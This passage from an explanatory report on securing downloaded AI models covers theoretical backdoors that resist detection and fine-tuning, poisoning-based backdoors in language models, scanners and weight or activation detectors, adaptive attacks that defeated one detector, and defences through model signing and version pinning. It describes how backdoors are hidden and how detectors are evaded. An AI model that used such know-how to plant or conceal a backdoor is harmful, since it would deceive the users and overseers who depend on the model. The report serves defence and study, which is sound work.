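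Anthropic's results of November 30 come closer, because they concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic found a much faster quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. The cosine backdoor depends on problems about unstructured lattices, which lack those properties. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

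Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who helped prove the backdoor theorem, called the new attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). A broader claim, of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, failed in August when three researchers showed that the algorithm could not work (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026)). Cryptographers also still rely on planted cliques, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) builds public-key encryption on them.

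All three assumptions therefore still stood in early December 2026. The theorem's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, but their two constructions that stay hidden when the weights are inspected apply only to very simple networks. A language model has many layers, and training changes nearly all its random initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the two backdoors could survive such training. The cosine backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other and learn k.

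A user might try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training can fail, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that ordinary training no longer changes it, though a user who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it learned nothing. The user could also average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows how large the alterations are can choose a larger trigger.

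### Backdoors planted through training data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for defenders when the attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. The attacker prepares examples with and without the trigger and labels each with the behaviour the model should learn. If training succeeds, the training program has learned to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the trigger too, so the attacker can't install a trigger rule that is too complex for the defender to learn.

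Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a secret key designed to be hard to learn.

This helps an investigator who has already collected examples of an attack, but not someone who has just downloaded a model and has none. The proof also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, which a malicious publisher can do.

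### How well detectors work on language models

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, needs no examples. It has the model generate text and looks for traces of a memorised trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20 percent.

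The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text, which is less likely when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor.

A static check would suit a model hub better because it doesn't run the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents one that calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But attackers who knew which part of the model the method examined defeated it in all 16 attempts.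 In the eight models where they filled that part with noise, the backdoor still worked every time. In eight other models, the trigger still ranked first at some single place in the weights, but the method's combined score no longer picked it out.

Other detectors monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion weights switch from English to French or German. Patterns in this activity separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. In earlier work, simple probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, even without knowledge of the trigger. Such a monitor could stop a bad answer, but it can't certify that a file is safe before use.

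None of these methods justifies calling an unknown model clean. A positive result from the Microsoft scanner is a good reason to reject a model, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that the model is clean, especially if the attacker could test it against the same scanner first.

### Signing a model, step by step

*What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), starts from the premise that nobody can find malicious behaviour simply by looking at the weights. The foundation's answer is to record where a model came from. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents the foundation's OMS specification, which works for any file format and any size of model.

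For the small tinyLM repository, with its seven files, the steps would be:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of every file's path and hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this list in more detail.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and adds the signature to the download.
4. The user's software checks the signature against the publisher the user expects.
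5. It hashes each downloaded file and compares the results with the manifest. It should also reject any file that isn't on the list, such as an extra Python script.
6. If everything matches, it loads the model.

Checking the signature before loading matters because a pickle file or Python script can run during loading, and a later check would be too late to prevent that. The signature covers the configuration, code and chat template as well as the weights, so checking it detects changes that the safetensors rules can't.

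A publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to an online identity and records them in a public log. With the first two methods, the user must get the publisher's key from a trusted source other than the model's page.

### Adoption

The OpenSSF group released version 1.0 of its signing software on April 4, 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The clearest case of adoption is NVIDIA, which says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Because this covers only one company's models in its own catalogue, it is weak evidence of adoption across the millions of repositories on the Hub.

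In April, Google (2025) planned to build signing into the upload process of model hubs and into machine-learning libraries, so that developers would not have to change their code. That would matter more than the specification itself, since people rarely take optional security steps, as the record of safetensors conversions shows. Google also wanted to sign datasets. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, signed records could help investigators find the models trained on it.

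### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key signed these bytes and that nobody has changed them since. An attacker who steals the publisher's Hub password but not the signing key can upload a backdoored model, but can't sign it as the publisher.

A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest or that the model is safe. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed their repository under their own name, so checking signatures would have protected only users who insisted on OpenAI's. An honest publisher can also sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data.

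A company's signature also doesn't apply to converted copies of its model. When a volunteer quantizes the model and publishes it as GGUF, the weights change, so the user has to trust the volunteer. Rounding the weights to erase hidden data also changes them, so the user has to verify the signature before rounding.

A signature can be trusted only if the cryptography behind it is secure. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the new post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST. The companies kept their methods secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. If attackers learned to break a signature scheme, they could forge a publisher's signature on any model, so signing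 software needs to let publishers replace the scheme and sign their models again.

### Pinning one exact version

A repository's owner can upload new files at any time, as Mir2k did with its chat templates. Software that downloads the latest version may get files that nobody has reviewed. To prevent this, a user can pin one version by its full identifier, a code that the version-control system calculates from the contents. If the owner changes a file, the new version gets a different identifier.

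| Day | What happens | Latest version | Version pinned on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | a reviewer approves version A | A | A |
| Tuesday | the owner uploads a hostile template as version B | B | A |
| Wednesday | the owner restores the old template as version C | C | A |

Someone who downloaded the latest version on Tuesday got the hostile template. A reviewer who looked again on Wednesday would see only the harmless one unless they checked the history. The user who had pinned the approved version got the approved files on all three days. Pinning would also have closed the 0.3-second gap in Diffusers, because both requests would have fetched the same version.

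The pin has to be the full identifier, because an owner can move a name such as "main" or "v1.0" to different files. For a single file outside a repository, the user can record its hash at the time of the review and check the file against that hash before each use.

Pinning and signing solve different problems. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controls a download server could serve it instead of the current one. A pin prevents this substitution, but it applies only to the files it covers, so it would not have affected the command that the fake Privacy Filter's script fetched from another website.

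A user who pins a version also misses later fixes, and has to review a new version before moving the pin. Comparing the two versions' manifests makes the review quicker. If only the template's hash has changed, the reviewer can read a few kilobytes of text and skip the 16 GB of weights.
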